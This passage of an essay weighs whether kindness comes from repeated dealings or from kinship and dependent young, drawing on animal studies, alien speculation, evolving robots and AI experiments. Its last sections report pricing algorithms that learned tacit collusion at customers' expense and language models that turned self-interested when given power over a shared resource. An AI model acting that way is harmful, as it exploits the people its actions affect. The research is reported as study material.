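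All this reduces the number of independent origins of care, but it's hard to say by how much. If mammals inherited a tendency to console, then ravens, elephants, prairie voles and chimpanzees represent two origins rather than four, one in birds and one in mammals. If consolation in both groups built on a tendency to catch fear from others, inherited from early fish, those two origins are not fully independent. They still don't count as one, because catching fear is not care, and zebrafish share that tendency but are not known to console each other. A fair count for birds and mammals might be somewhere between one and two.

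### What one more species adds

Even a large number of independent origins would not help us choose between the two views if both predicted them equally well. Under Bayes' theorem, we multiply the prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other.

Suppose the two views are equally likely to begin with. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

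| Species has | Chance of care on the repeated-interaction view | Chance of care on the evolutionary-conditions view | Probability of the repeated-interaction view if care is found | Probability if care is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated interaction, with relatives or dependent young** | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **Repeated interaction only** | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| **Relatives or dependent young only** | 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |

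Most species that people think of as kind, including elephants, chimpanzees and ravens, belong in the first row. Each new discovery of care in such a species multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.6, which is 1, so the odds would still be even after a hundred discoveries.

In the second row, finding care in one species multiplies the odds in favour of the repeated-interaction view by 0.5/0.05, or 10. Finding no care multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Finding no care in three independent species would reduce the probability of the repeated-interaction view from 50 to 13 per cent.

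The same arithmetic shows why shared ancestry matters. Suppose the chances in the first row were 60 and 50 per cent, so that each species with care multiplied the odds by 1.2. Ten species that evolved care independently would raise the probability of the repeated-interaction view to 86 per cent. If all ten had inherited care from one ancestor, they would count as a single origin, and the probability would be only about 55 per cent.

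### Failures that nobody counts

The table assumes that we can tell without error whether a species cares, but real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test detects care in 80 per cent of the species that have it, and wrongly reports it in 20 per cent of those that don't. The probability that a species in the second row tests positive is then 50 per cent on the repeated-interaction view and 23 per cent on the other, so the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 2.2.

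Unpublished failures can weaken the evidence further. If twenty teams use this test on twenty independent species of the same kind, and journals print only the successes, the chance of at least one published success is over 99 per cent on either view. A reader who sees a single success and doesn't know about the other nineteen teams learns almost nothing about which view is right.

Published studies are a poor basis for estimating what share of social animals care about others, because researchers tend to choose species that look promising. They study elephants and ravens partly because these animals have a reputation for intelligence, and many tests of unprompted giving deliberately include cooperative breeders. That is a sensible way to find out whether any animal cares. Nobody knows how many tests that found no kindness have gone unpublished, though some have appeared in print, including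 the one in which fruit bats didn't release their companions.

Many other animals live in shoals, flocks and herds without any known sign of care. Hardly anyone has tested them, so we shouldn't assume they all lack it. But they are the species we most need to know about to test the claim that repeated dealings tend to produce kindness.

Powell and Mariscal consider a similar objection about eyes. About 70 lineages have simple eyespots but never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They reply that an outcome can be unlikely in any one lineage and still be likely to appear somewhere in the history of life. For example, if each of 500 independent social lineages had a 1 per cent chance of evolving care, the chance that at least one would evolve it would be about 99 per cent.

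This is a good reply for someone who thinks that kindness will evolve somewhere on most planets with animals. It doesn't help the repeated-interaction view, for which a success rate of 1 per cent would be a very bad result. A defender might say that other lineages solved the same problem differently, and Losos warns in *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint* that species can respond differently to similar pressures. The clients of cleaner fish, which chase or abandon cheats, are a likely example. But if punishment often solves that problem, repeated interaction gives us much less reason to expect care.

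### Cases that separate the two views

Few real cases fit neatly into the second or third row, but some come closer than a troop of monkeys does. In each case below, one condition is present and another is missing or much weaker.

| Case | Present | Missing or weak | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vampire bats and newly caught orphans** | Dependent young | Earlier dealings | Some females nursed them | Evolutionary conditions, moderately |
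| **Chimpanzees and bonobos in food tests** | Long-term companions | Shared infant care | Little unprompted giving | Evolutionary conditions, moderately |
| **Meadow voles sharing a cage** | Regular contact | Pair living, shared infant care | No consolation | Evolutionary conditions, weakly |
| **Cleaner fish and their clients** | Repeated dealings | Relatedness, shared young | Cooperation without known care | Evolutionary conditions, weakly |
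| **Vampire bats that began as strangers** | Repeated dealings | Relatedness | Some came to feed each other | Repeated interaction, weakly |
| **Rats raised by another strain** | Regular contact | Genetic similarity | Most freed strangers of the foster strain | Repeated interaction, weakly |
| **Honeybee workers and larvae** | Relatives, dependent young | Lasting ties to particular larvae | Feeding without good evidence of care | Repeated interaction, weakly |
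| **Zebrafish** | Life in shoals | Parental care | They catch fear and approach a fish they saw in distress | Neither, so far |

The orphaned bats are the clearest case of help for dependent young without a previous relationship. The repeated-interaction view does not explain why a female would start nursing a pup she has never met. The evidence is only moderate because the females were captive and may have nursed without concern for the pups. Chimpanzees and bonobos also have dependent young, so their results bear on shared care, not on parental care in general.

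The adult bats and fostered rats only weakly support the repeated-interaction view, because contact may have redirected a capacity that evolved within families. It is hard to tell what an insect feels, so the honeybees are only weak evidence against the evolutionary-conditions view.

Zebrafish may be the most promising species for a better test. They live in shoals but scatter their eggs and give them no care, so any concern for companions could not be an extension of parental feeling. Akinrinade and colleagues cite earlier work in which zebrafish reacted more strongly to fear in familiar fish than in strangers. Reddon and Swaney suggest that coordinating against predators may have been important when empathy first emerged. If so, part of empathy came from living in groups rather than from raising young.

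Researchers could test whether zebrafish have more than that ingredient by letting a fish give up food to relieve a familiar companion's distress, in a tank it already knew to be free of predators. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the task might be too difficult for a fish. But if zebrafish reliably gave up the food, and did so more for long-standing companions than for strangers, the result would be more informative about the repeated-interaction view than evidence of kindness in another dozen mammal species.

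## Would intelligent life elsewhere be kind?

Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so any answer has to extrapolate from life on this planet. Whether intelligent aliens would care about each other is also a separate question from whether they would care about another species. Chimpanzees console their companions but kill members of neighbouring groups, so aliens could likewise care for one another and still treat humans as pests.

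### What evolution might repeat

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum is sure that any aliens evolved. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, he argues that complex life can't appear all at once. It has to build up from something simple, which happens only if natural selection preserves useful changes and removes harmful ones. Selection also has the same limits everywhere. For example, there are only a few ways to move through air or water, and flight evolved four times on Earth, each time with wings. Kershenbaum thinks the mathematics of evolution limits social life in a similar way, so animals on any planet will cooperate when both partners gain.

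Cooperation for mutual gain is almost no evidence of care. Kershenbaum gets closer to kindness when he turns to relatedness, which drives much of the cooperation on Earth. He concedes that this argument is less secure, because nobody knows what aliens have in place of genes, so their social life might be completely different.

Even a modest change in inheritance could greatly affect whether kindness evolves. Suppose aliens carry one copy of each gene, and a child takes each gene at random from one of four unrelated parents. Two full siblings would then be related by 1/4, compared with 1/2 in humans. If helping a sibling lowered the helper's fitness by 1 and raised the sibling's by 3, the return would be 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the helper loses, so selection would no longer favour it. A parent would also be related to its child by only 1/4, which would weaken selection for parental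 care. If aliens instead budded off identical copies of themselves, relatedness would be 1, and selection could favour extreme self-sacrifice. That would not require kind feelings, since the stalk cells of a clonal slime mould also sacrifice themselves and feel nothing for the spores.

Kershenbaum's book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* makes a stronger claim than the interview. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, the book says aliens very likely have families and pets and care for their children and relatives. "Very likely" is too strong, because whether aliens care for relatives depends on how they inherit their traits.

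Conway Morris (2024), in *Meeting the Aliens*, also expects evolution to repeat itself. He thinks biologists can make reasonable predictions about aliens' senses, movement and social systems, and that aliens will evolve agriculture and intelligence. Eusociality, which evolved many times in insects and also in mammals, is the one social system he calls almost certain. If he is right, some alien societies will almost certainly resemble a honeybee colony, whose close cooperation is not evidence of kindness.

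Conway Morris also acknowledges that if intelligence is as inevitable as eyes, the galaxy should contain a good deal of it, yet the search for alien signals has found none. The silence has many possible explanations, and one is that intelligence is much less likely to evolve than he thinks. If so, his confidence about alien societies may be misplaced too.

### Conditions that could differ

Biologists can also use theory to work out what must be true of life on any planet. In 2019 Samuel Levin and colleagues did this for complex aliens, meaning those with many specialised parts that work together, as eyes and kidneys do. Complexity on Earth grew through a few major transitions, in which individuals that could once reproduce alone became parts of a larger individual. Genes combined into genomes, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies.

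A major transition requires something that removes nearly all conflict between the parts. An animal's body grows from a single cell, so its cells carry the same genes, and the eggs or sperm pass on a skin cell's genes along with their own. Early ant colonies each began with a queen that had mated once, so the workers were full sisters. Unrelated partners can also make the transition if neither can reproduce without the other. Some aphids and the bacteria inside them come close to this, with the bacteria making amino acids that the aphids' food lacks. Levin and colleagues therefore predict that complex aliens will be groups within groups, with something at each level that aligns the parts' interests.

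This prediction is about as well founded as one about aliens can be, but it applies to the parts of an individual and leaves open how whole individuals treat each other. Tigers and vampire bats both arose through the same transitions among genes and cells, yet only the bats feed their companions. The theory also gives some reason to doubt that cooperation leads to kindness in general. The most complete cooperation on Earth arose where conflicts of interest had almost vanished, and a part can help its partner by serving itself when their interests match.

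In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow argues that any species able to send a message between stars must be social and cooperative and must pass on knowledge, because a solitary animal, however clever, would be very unlikely to accumulate enough of it. He thinks the species' attitude to strangers would depend on its ancestors' enemies. If those ancestors competed mainly with rival bands of their own species, as human ancestors probably did, the aliens would tend to favour their own group, and humans would do well to stress their friendliness. If the rival was another intelligent species, the aliens might have evolved into "obligate xenophobes", automatically hostile to any other intelligent species and convinced that peace with one was madness. Barkow developed the idea from his chapter in *Extraterrestrial Altruism*, a collection edited by Douglas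 Vakoch.

Barkow's xenophobes could be very kind to each other, so they illustrate well why the two kinds of kindness need separate treatment. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that ancient enemies leave a lasting attitude. He infers a history of conflict between human groups from people's readiness to form hostile groups, and he calls this inference somewhat circular. Attitudes to outsiders can also change within a lifetime, as they seem to have done in the rats that lived with a rat of another strain.

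Another of Barkow's imaginary species would be a better test of where kindness comes from. Its young hatch alone, as frogs do, and start learning from others only at a later stage, so nobody knows whose children are whose. Barkow uses it to predict a society without inherited rank. Such a species would also have repeated dealings without family life, a combination that is hard to find in intelligent animals on Earth. Its members would trade favours without caring about each other if the evolutionary-conditions view is right, but would come to care if the repeated-interaction view is right. We can't determine which would happen from a thought experiment, but it does show that a technological species need not have had parents in any sense that matters for kindness.

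Aliens could also have a conscience that demands things humans find horrifying, as Darwin thought intelligent hive-bees would. In 1986, the philosopher Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson argued that an intelligent species could evolve rules it considered highly moral but which allowed cannibalism or the killing of parents. This possibility is a good reason not to assume that aliens with a morality would be kind. But it isn't evidence that species with such rules are common, because we can imagine almost anything about aliens.

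### Would an old civilisation be kinder?

Some people expect civilisations to become kinder over time, however they began. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, the futurist John Smart (2021) proposes that ethics and empathy grow as the networks that hold a civilisation together become more complex. He and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded a research community that looks for predictable stages in the history of the universe, like those an embryo passes through to become an adult. Smart thinks growing goodness may be one of these stages. He relies partly on Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, who argue that people have become more restrained over history.

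Smart admits there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". He offers no way to measure a network's complexity or its empathy. His evidence also comes from a single civilisation, whose members could already sympathise with each other when it began, so it can't show that networks create concern where there was none. One reader objected that western civilisation took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome, which makes the trend very uneven.

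A more modest argument is that civilisations with powerful weapons must restrain themselves or perish, so the old ones will be restrained. But restraint can come from fear as well as kindness, or from policing, as it does in honeybee colonies.

Hanson doubts that an old civilisation would keep its ancestors' habits, whether kind or cruel. He estimates that humans will meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, which is longer than predators have existed on Earth. He also expects deliberate design to replace natural selection as the source of most lasting traits within about a thousand years. If other civilisations take the same path, their distant ancestors' family life may be a poor guide to what they are like when we meet them.

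In a 2014 reply to Barkow on Cato Unbound, Hanson relied more on continued selection. He argued that civilisations millions of years old should have adapted far more to their later surroundings than to the place where they evolved. He expects them to work out in detail how humans might eventually help or harm them and to behave accordingly, rather than to be friendly or hostile in general. In animals, this is called calculated reciprocity, and a species with nothing to offer could expect very little from it.

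Kershenbaum replied to Hanson's review that they did not disagree much. He explained that he had confined his expectations about life after biology to one chapter because he is a zoologist and is also interested in aliens without technology. That is a fair defence of most of the book, but Hanson's objection still applies to its claims about the aliens that humans might meet.

Hanson's argument is weakest where it assumes that old values will not survive. Beings that design their descendants will use the values they already have, and parents who care about others may want children who do the same. He allows that a group could keep its early character forever if it gained complete control over its evolution. But he thinks partial control would only change the form of competition. A world government that answered to a majority of voters, for instance, would favour whoever was best at winning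 majorities. A civilisation would therefore keep its early kindness only if it learned to limit competition before competition eroded that kindness.

### Doing without kindness

*Niceness is unnatural* (Nate Soares, 2022) raises a more basic objection. It is about artificial intelligence, but much of its reasoning applies to any mind unlike a human one. It begins with a good argument for the repeated-interaction view, which Soares rejects. According to this argument, there may be only a few ways for a young mind to succeed among others that have desires of their own. Those who want to make deals but don't really care do worse because they are often detected, and sociopaths have not replaced everyone else. Perhaps repeated dealings reward real concern because it is easier to verify than a good imitation.

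Soares replies that concern for others helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by helping them form alliances, and that other traits could have served the same purpose. A creature might rely on a long record of honesty, have a mind that others can read directly, or merge with its allies. Theorists have shown that computer programs able to inspect each other's code can cooperate without affection, even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This requires a guarantee that each program is running the code its partner inspects, and evolved animals may rarely have a guarantee like that.

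Life on Earth supports this part of the argument, since reef fish and plants can stop their partners from cheating without caring about them. Intelligent partners that can deceive each other may need more than this to cooperate.

Even if aliens solved the problem of trust by adopting some of each other's goals, Soares thinks the result might not look like human kindness. Their evolution would determine how much of another's goals they adopt, how long their patience lasts, what they count as cheating, and how they treat those who only pretend to care. Power often corrupts humans, and a different sort of power might corrupt another species in a different way that an outsider would not know to watch for.

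Human empathy may also depend on a shortcut in the brain, which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky describe in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a supplement to their book about artificial intelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Early humans needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains were hard to model, but each person could use their own, similar brain as a template. Imagining another person's pain would then hurt a little, because it used the same machinery that produces one's own pain. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill because humans evolved these feelings before they were clever enough to work out their alliances explicitly. Aliens that became good at mathematics earlier in their evolution might have based their alliances only on exact relatedness or explicit agreements.

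Evidence from animals counts against part of this story. Prairie voles and ravens both comfort their companions, and voles have nothing like tribal politics. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that empathy may have roots long before the first primates. But if some form of care evolved more than once, even with partly shared machinery, it can't depend on every detail of human history. It may still depend on conditions that voles, ravens and humans share, such as lasting bonds and helpless young, and aliens might lack those.

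Once a species had evolved intelligence, that intelligence could also change its values. People feel they must save a child drowning in front of them, but they feel much less obligation to one they can't see. Soares points out that a mind that noticed this inconsistency might resolve it by extending its concern to distant strangers or by discarding the concern. The result is therefore hard to predict, but he gives no reason to think evolved aliens would discard their concern more often than extend it.

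Some humans have extended their sympathy to all people. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that all souls are equal before God played a large part in ending slavery in most of the world, and they doubt that people would inevitably have reached universal concern by another path. Nobody can rerun history to check, but Buddhist and Stoic writers also taught concern for all people, which suggests there was more than one path, although all these paths started from human sympathy.

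### How rare is a lucky accident?

In an August 2023 debate with the engineer George Hotz, Yudkowsky said he might give aliens he knew nothing about "something like a five percent chance of being nice", according to a listener's transcript. Hotz had asked what would happen if aliens came to Earth, so the figure refers to kindness towards humans. Yudkowsky and Soares are less definite in their supplement. They are unsure how often aliens would be kind, and would be "only saddened, not shocked" if just 1 per cent of those we met cared about other species. They would find that result believable, but they do not present it as an estimate.

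Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, criticised the reasoning behind such low numbers in an exchange with Soares the same year. He used "kindness" to mean giving at least a little weight to what weaker beings want, perhaps a millionth of one's resources. He said he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind. But Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that contributed to kindness, including trading favours, living near allies, and being unable to keep exact track of kinship and debts, and Christiano saw no reason to think that humans were unusually lucky to have them. If ten separate things made humans kinder, other species will probably have some of them, or others with a similar effect.

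A long list of causes can support either side, depending on whether kindness needs all of them or only some. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and each is present in half of intelligent species, independently of the others. (The numbers are invented.)

| Causes needed for kindness | Share of species that would be kind |
|---|---|
| **At least 1 of 10** | 99.9% |
| **At least 3 of 10** | 95% |
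| **At least 5 of 10** | 62% |
| **At least 8 of 10** | 5.5% |
| **All 10** | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky's figure would be about right if kindness needed eight of the ten causes, but neither he nor Christiano has direct evidence of how many it needs. Voles comfort their companions without language, religion or much ability to reason about each other's thoughts, which suggests that this kind of kindness needs fairly few. Kindness to complete strangers seems to need more, since there is little good evidence of it even in bonobos. The causes are also probably not independent. A species with helpless young is likely to have lasting bonds too, so there should be more species with nearly all of the causes, and more with hardly any, than the table implies.

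Christiano also argued that a single observed case is some evidence. Humans are the only species we know of with advanced technology, and they are at least slightly kind to weaker creatures. Suppose we started with two equally likely hypotheses, that half of intelligent species are kind or that only 5 per cent are. Human kindness is ten times as likely under the first hypothesis, so observing it would raise that hypothesis's probability from 50 to 91 per cent.

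The obvious objection is that any species will be tempted to think its own peculiarities are universal, as when humans enjoy art and so imagine that aliens do too. Christiano replied that kindness is different, because even an unkind species would want to know whether a more powerful one would be kind to it. The question therefore doesn't depend on humans being kind, whereas a question about alien art might depend on humans loving art.

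This is a good reply if kindness means only giving some weight to what others want. It gets weaker as we add human details to the definition, because we would then be fitting the definition to a result we already know. Humans also raise very dependent children with help from others, so the human case is mainly evidence about species that do something similar, and it isn't evidence of how many such species there are.

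### Kindness to another species

Yudkowsky's estimate could be right even if many alien species are kind among themselves. If half of intelligent species cared about their own companions, and one in ten of those also cared about other species, only 5 per cent would be kind to humans. Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of past societies, gives a reason to expect far more species to care about their companions than about other species. Most people are reluctant to kill other people, and those who want a massacre often have to portray the victims as less than human. Aliens would not need to do this, because humans would already be a different species. He thinks aliens that evolved under similar pressures would probably have no qualms about exterminating us.

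Humans' treatment of animals is the best evidence available, and it is mixed. Christiano pointed out that people care a little about what cows want and don't kill them for trivial reasons. Critics answered that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. A species with humans' level of kindness might therefore leave a weaker species alone if it gave up almost nothing by doing so, but sacrifice it for a moderate gain. The weaker species would fare better than under indifference, though perhaps not much better.

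Soares suggests that wide concern requires an unusual combination. A species must depend on more than its relatives, be too limited to calculate what each act of help will return, and develop too quickly for selection to narrow its sympathies again. He guesses, with great uncertainty, that many aliens would trade with humans grudgingly but kill them if humans were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly. Peaceful trade between equals would therefore be poor evidence of kindness. A better test, as with orphans and the dying, is how a species treats those who have nothing to offer it.

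Even aliens that passed this test might be unwelcome. In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), humans meet the Babyeaters, an alien species whose ancestors had far more young than they could feed. Groups survived by eating most of them, and parents who secretly spared their own children were cheats. The Babyeaters are honest and loyal to each other, and they regard eating their children as the essence of goodness, though the children are conscious and suffer terribly. Under their morality, parents must treat each other fairly, but the children's interests don't count.

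The other species, the Superhappies, cannot bear anyone's suffering. They want to stop the Babyeaters' children from suffering and to remove pain and embarrassment from human life. In return, they offer to adopt some human and Babyeater values. By most definitions they are the kindest characters in the story, since they care about strangers' suffering for its own sake. But in one of the story's two endings, humans blow up one of their own inhabited star systems to keep the Superhappies away.

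Soares and Christiano disagreed about how likely this kind of help is. Soares thought that humans who met a weaker alien species would be tempted to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted, and that other minds would have their own distortions. Christiano answered that most people would try something else if they saw that their help was unwelcome. Human history has examples of both responses. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Christian missionaries who felt obliged to convert foreign peoples, by force if persuasion failed, because they cared about these peoples and wanted to save them from Hell.

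## Do agents that did not evolve learn to care?

Every animal that interacts repeatedly with companions is also a product of evolution, so animal studies can never fully separate the effects of the two. Studies of artificial agents can partly separate them. Researchers can simulate robots that have relatives but no helpless young, and they can make two programs with no ancestors interact a million times. If such an agent kept cooperating with a partner that could no longer retaliate or repay it, the prospect of punishment or repayment would no longer explain its behaviour, though habit still might.

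### Robots with relatives

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated small wheeled robots that foraged in groups of eight. A robot earned points by pushing food to a white wall. It could keep the points for an item or give them up, in which case the other seven split a reward. A network with 33 connections used the robot's sensor readings to control its wheels and determine whether it shared. The strengths of those connections were its genes, which were random at first. For 500 generations, robots with more points were more likely to pass on their genes, with some mutation and mixing.

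The team varied relatedness by filling groups with different proportions of clones. They also varied how many points a robot lost by sharing and how many the others gained. They tried 25 combinations, with 20 separate populations for each. The robots started at random positions and had no memory, so they could not favour relatives or repay favours.

Hamilton's rule correctly predicted when sharing would evolve. Robots came to share most of their food when relatedness was above the ratio of the sharer's loss to the others' gain, and very little when it was below. When the two were equal, sharing drifted around its starting level of a half. Unrelated robots almost stopped sharing, even when the others gained a hundred times what the sharer lost.

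The fit is impressive because many mutations had large effects that depended on the robot's other genes, which might have upset the rule. But the costs and benefits simply added together, and nobody disputes the rule in that case. The more useful result for the question of kindness is that relatedness was enough to produce sacrifice in agents that neither fed young nor were fed by parents. The robots didn't need to feel anything, since the "decision" to share was one number output by a tiny network.

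Waibel's robots couldn't test the repeated-interaction view, because they had no memory of one another. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) gave each simulated robot a lasting partner. Robots sometimes got stuck and couldn't forage. A stuck robot broke free five times faster if its partner came and waited beside it, but the partner lost foraging time by doing so. Robots paired with clones evolved to help about four times as often as expected by chance. Robots paired with unrelated partners evolved to avoid a stuck partner, because bumping into it could trap them too.

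André and Nolfi then added a memory of how often the partner had helped. In ten populations of unrelated pairs, reciprocity still hadn't evolved after 2,000 generations. The researchers showed that the robots were capable of it by breeding a reciprocating robot, which they did by rewarding the right behaviour directly. When they released about one of these per generation into evolving populations, reciprocity survived in all 15 simulations. It had trouble getting started because a selfish robot was at least 15 mutations away from an efficient reciprocator, and the half-formed versions did badly, some because they were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat.

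This is a serious problem for the idea that repeated dealings produce even reciprocity, let alone care, and it counts against the suggestion that reciprocity starts within families. When the researchers began with robots that helped everyone and then paired them with non-relatives, helping disappeared before any robot evolved to make it conditional. Reciprocity also failed to evolve when robots had a clone as a partner half the time and then only unrelated partners. But one set of simulations can't show that reciprocity is always this hard to evolve, and these robots couldn't learn during their lives, whereas an animal that learns may discover the value of returning favours without waiting for 15 lucky mutations.

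### Programs that learn from reward

The best-known example of learned cooperation comes at customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simple programs set prices for competing firms. Each program chose from 15 prices, remembered the last price each firm had charged, and gradually came to favour the choices that had earned it more. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. They still learned to keep prices high, and earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make.

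When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually recovered, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the threat of punishment kept prices high. Programs without memory couldn't punish price cuts, and they set nearly competitive prices. When the researchers set the programs to weight the next round's profit at only 35 per cent of this round's, the programs' extra profit fell to 16 per cent of a cartel's, and most of that could come from rounding in the list of prices. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that self-interested learners can learn to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation.

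So far this looks like cooperation that depends entirely on the power to retaliate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that the programs had even learned to retaliate against cheating. They trained 1,024 pairs, then stopped the learning and examined how the programs behaved. In 960 pairs, a program cut its price after they forced its partner to raise its own, even though raising a price is not cheating. Prices stayed high because neither program ever tried a well-planned series of price cuts, which could have earned it 17.5 per cent more on average against the partner it had trained with.

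The same experiments included a partner that always charged the cartel price and never retaliated. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the cartel price, the programs averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.22 with this one. They scored about as low with every unfamiliar partner, including ones that did retaliate, so they had probably learned to deal only with their training partner rather than to exploit weak ones. In a bat, cooperating with one companion but not with strangers would look like friendship, but here a table with 225 entries produced the same pattern.

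More advanced pricing programs may learn real punishment. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a newer learning method that reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds instead of a million. In 36 per cent of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable.

A simpler case shows why such learners shouldn't be expected to treat a powerless partner well. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studied players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that keep adjusting their behaviour in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. Let *r* be the probability that a partner cooperates after the player cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the player defects. Each act of cooperation costs the player *c* and brings back *br* on average through the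 partner's response, where *b* is the benefit of being helped. The player therefore learns to cooperate more if *br* > *c*, and less if *br* < *c*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, it learns to cooperate more only if *r* is above 1/3.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the partner's responsiveness in place of relatedness. A partner that can't respond has an *r* of 0, so each act of help loses the player 1 and brings back nothing. The player therefore learns to stop helping, whether the partner is always generous or always mean.

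Selfish learning can produce behaviour that looks forgiving. In simulations with 2,500 players that all learned at the same speed, everyone ended up defecting. When some learned faster than others, the slow learners stayed willing to return cooperation long enough for it to spread. The population settled on a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and, if the recipient of help gains twice what the helper gives up, also forgives just under half of all defections. The ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain, not sympathy, determines how often the strategy forgives.

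Rewarding these agents only for their own gains does not rule out their coming to care. Natural selection also favors only reproductive success, and it seems to have produced animals that care about each other. But a table of prices or a pair of probabilities is too simple to contain a motive of any kind, so the failure of these learners to care is weak evidence about richer minds. Their success at cooperating is more informative, because it shows that long and stable cooperation, even with some forgiveness, can come from repeated dealings without any care.

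### Language models

Language models are much richer agents. They first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and their developers then train them further to behave in certain ways. In 2025 Elif Akata and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was unforgiving in repeated games. After its partner defected once, it defected in every later round, even if the partner went back to cooperating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this result with experiments in which three other models of that period cooperated at least as much as a typical human player.

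Later models seem to understand the incentives well. For *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested six models on four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if they all cooperate. In single games the recent models nearly always defected. On a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation, the models' average payoff was 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when the same partners played repeatedly. When partners changed every round but could see each other's records, the average was at most 0.32. The models seem to have cooperated to get something in return. But the researchers had instructed them to maximise their own points, so the results don't show what they would do without that instruction.

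The last round of a game with a known length is a better test of care, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) analysed how 25 models played such games, many of them ten rounds long. The table gives results for three of the models. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

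| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic)** | 93% | 4.5% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro (Google)** | 78% | 2.8% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI)** | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

Gemini cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last, so its cooperation depended on having more rounds to play. Claude's cooperation depended on this at most partly. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for the Claude models, but can't rule out that they failed to reason backwards from the last round.

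Even if cooperation is an end in itself for Claude, the middle columns suggest something closer to fairness than to concern for the partner, because Claude nearly always repaid cooperation and almost never helped a partner that had just defected. The percentages are rough, since the leading models met each fixed opponent only once per game. A bat that regurgitates blood may also go hungry, whereas the points the models gave up were, as far as anyone knows, worth nothing to them outside the game.

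A partner that never had any power would be more revealing than one that loses it at the end. Researchers often study this case with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality for that reason. But a language model's generous split might only reflect how people write about sharing.

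Experiments with unequal groups are less encouraging. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), language models drew on a shared resource that could run out. Giving some members power over the others cut the groups' survival rate by 65 per cent on average, and by 87 per cent in the most destructive condition. In that condition, human judges rated 50 per cent of GPT-4o's reasoning as leader prosocial, down from 90 per cent, and all of GPT-5's reasoning as leader was self-interested. Each figure rests on about ten samples, but the results point in the direction we would expect if the models had cooperated partly because their equals could hold them accountable.

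Any kindness that language models show did not arise independently. They learned from the writing of a species that already cared about some of its members, much as ten monkey species might inherit consolation from one ancestor. Their developers' choices also matter. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over a similar succession, and repeated dealings with other agents don't explain either change.

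If researchers found good evidence that a language model cared about someone, it would show that a mind without helpless young or relatives of its own can learn to care from creatures that already do, but not that care arises where there is nobody to learn it from.

### Would evolving AIs have to be kind?

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that AIs which evolve, in a broad sense, will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. His example is four equally skilled foragers, two who share and two who don't. By luck, one of each pair finds more food than it can use while its partner finds nothing. The sharer feeds its partner, and when their luck reverses, the partner feeds it, so both survive, while the two who don't share die one after the other.

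The argument relies on diminishing returns, since surplus food does its owner little good. Suppose the value of food grows with the logarithm of the amount. Someone with 100 units who gives one away loses 0.01, while someone with one unit who receives another gains 0.69. Even a 2 per cent chance of one day receiving a gain that large would make the gift worthwhile. Vallstrom concludes that cooperation should increase with wealth, and that very advanced AIs would probably be cooperative.

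This argument is reasonable for partners who can repay, but it doesn't extend to the powerless, because a gift with no chance of return is still a loss, however small. Waibel's unrelated robots nearly stopped sharing even though the recipient gained a hundred times what the giver lost. AIs that reproduced by copying themselves would be more like the clones in those experiments, and selection might make them very generous to their own copies without giving them any reason to help humans. If Soares is right about other minds, these AIs also wouldn't need goodwill to trust each other.

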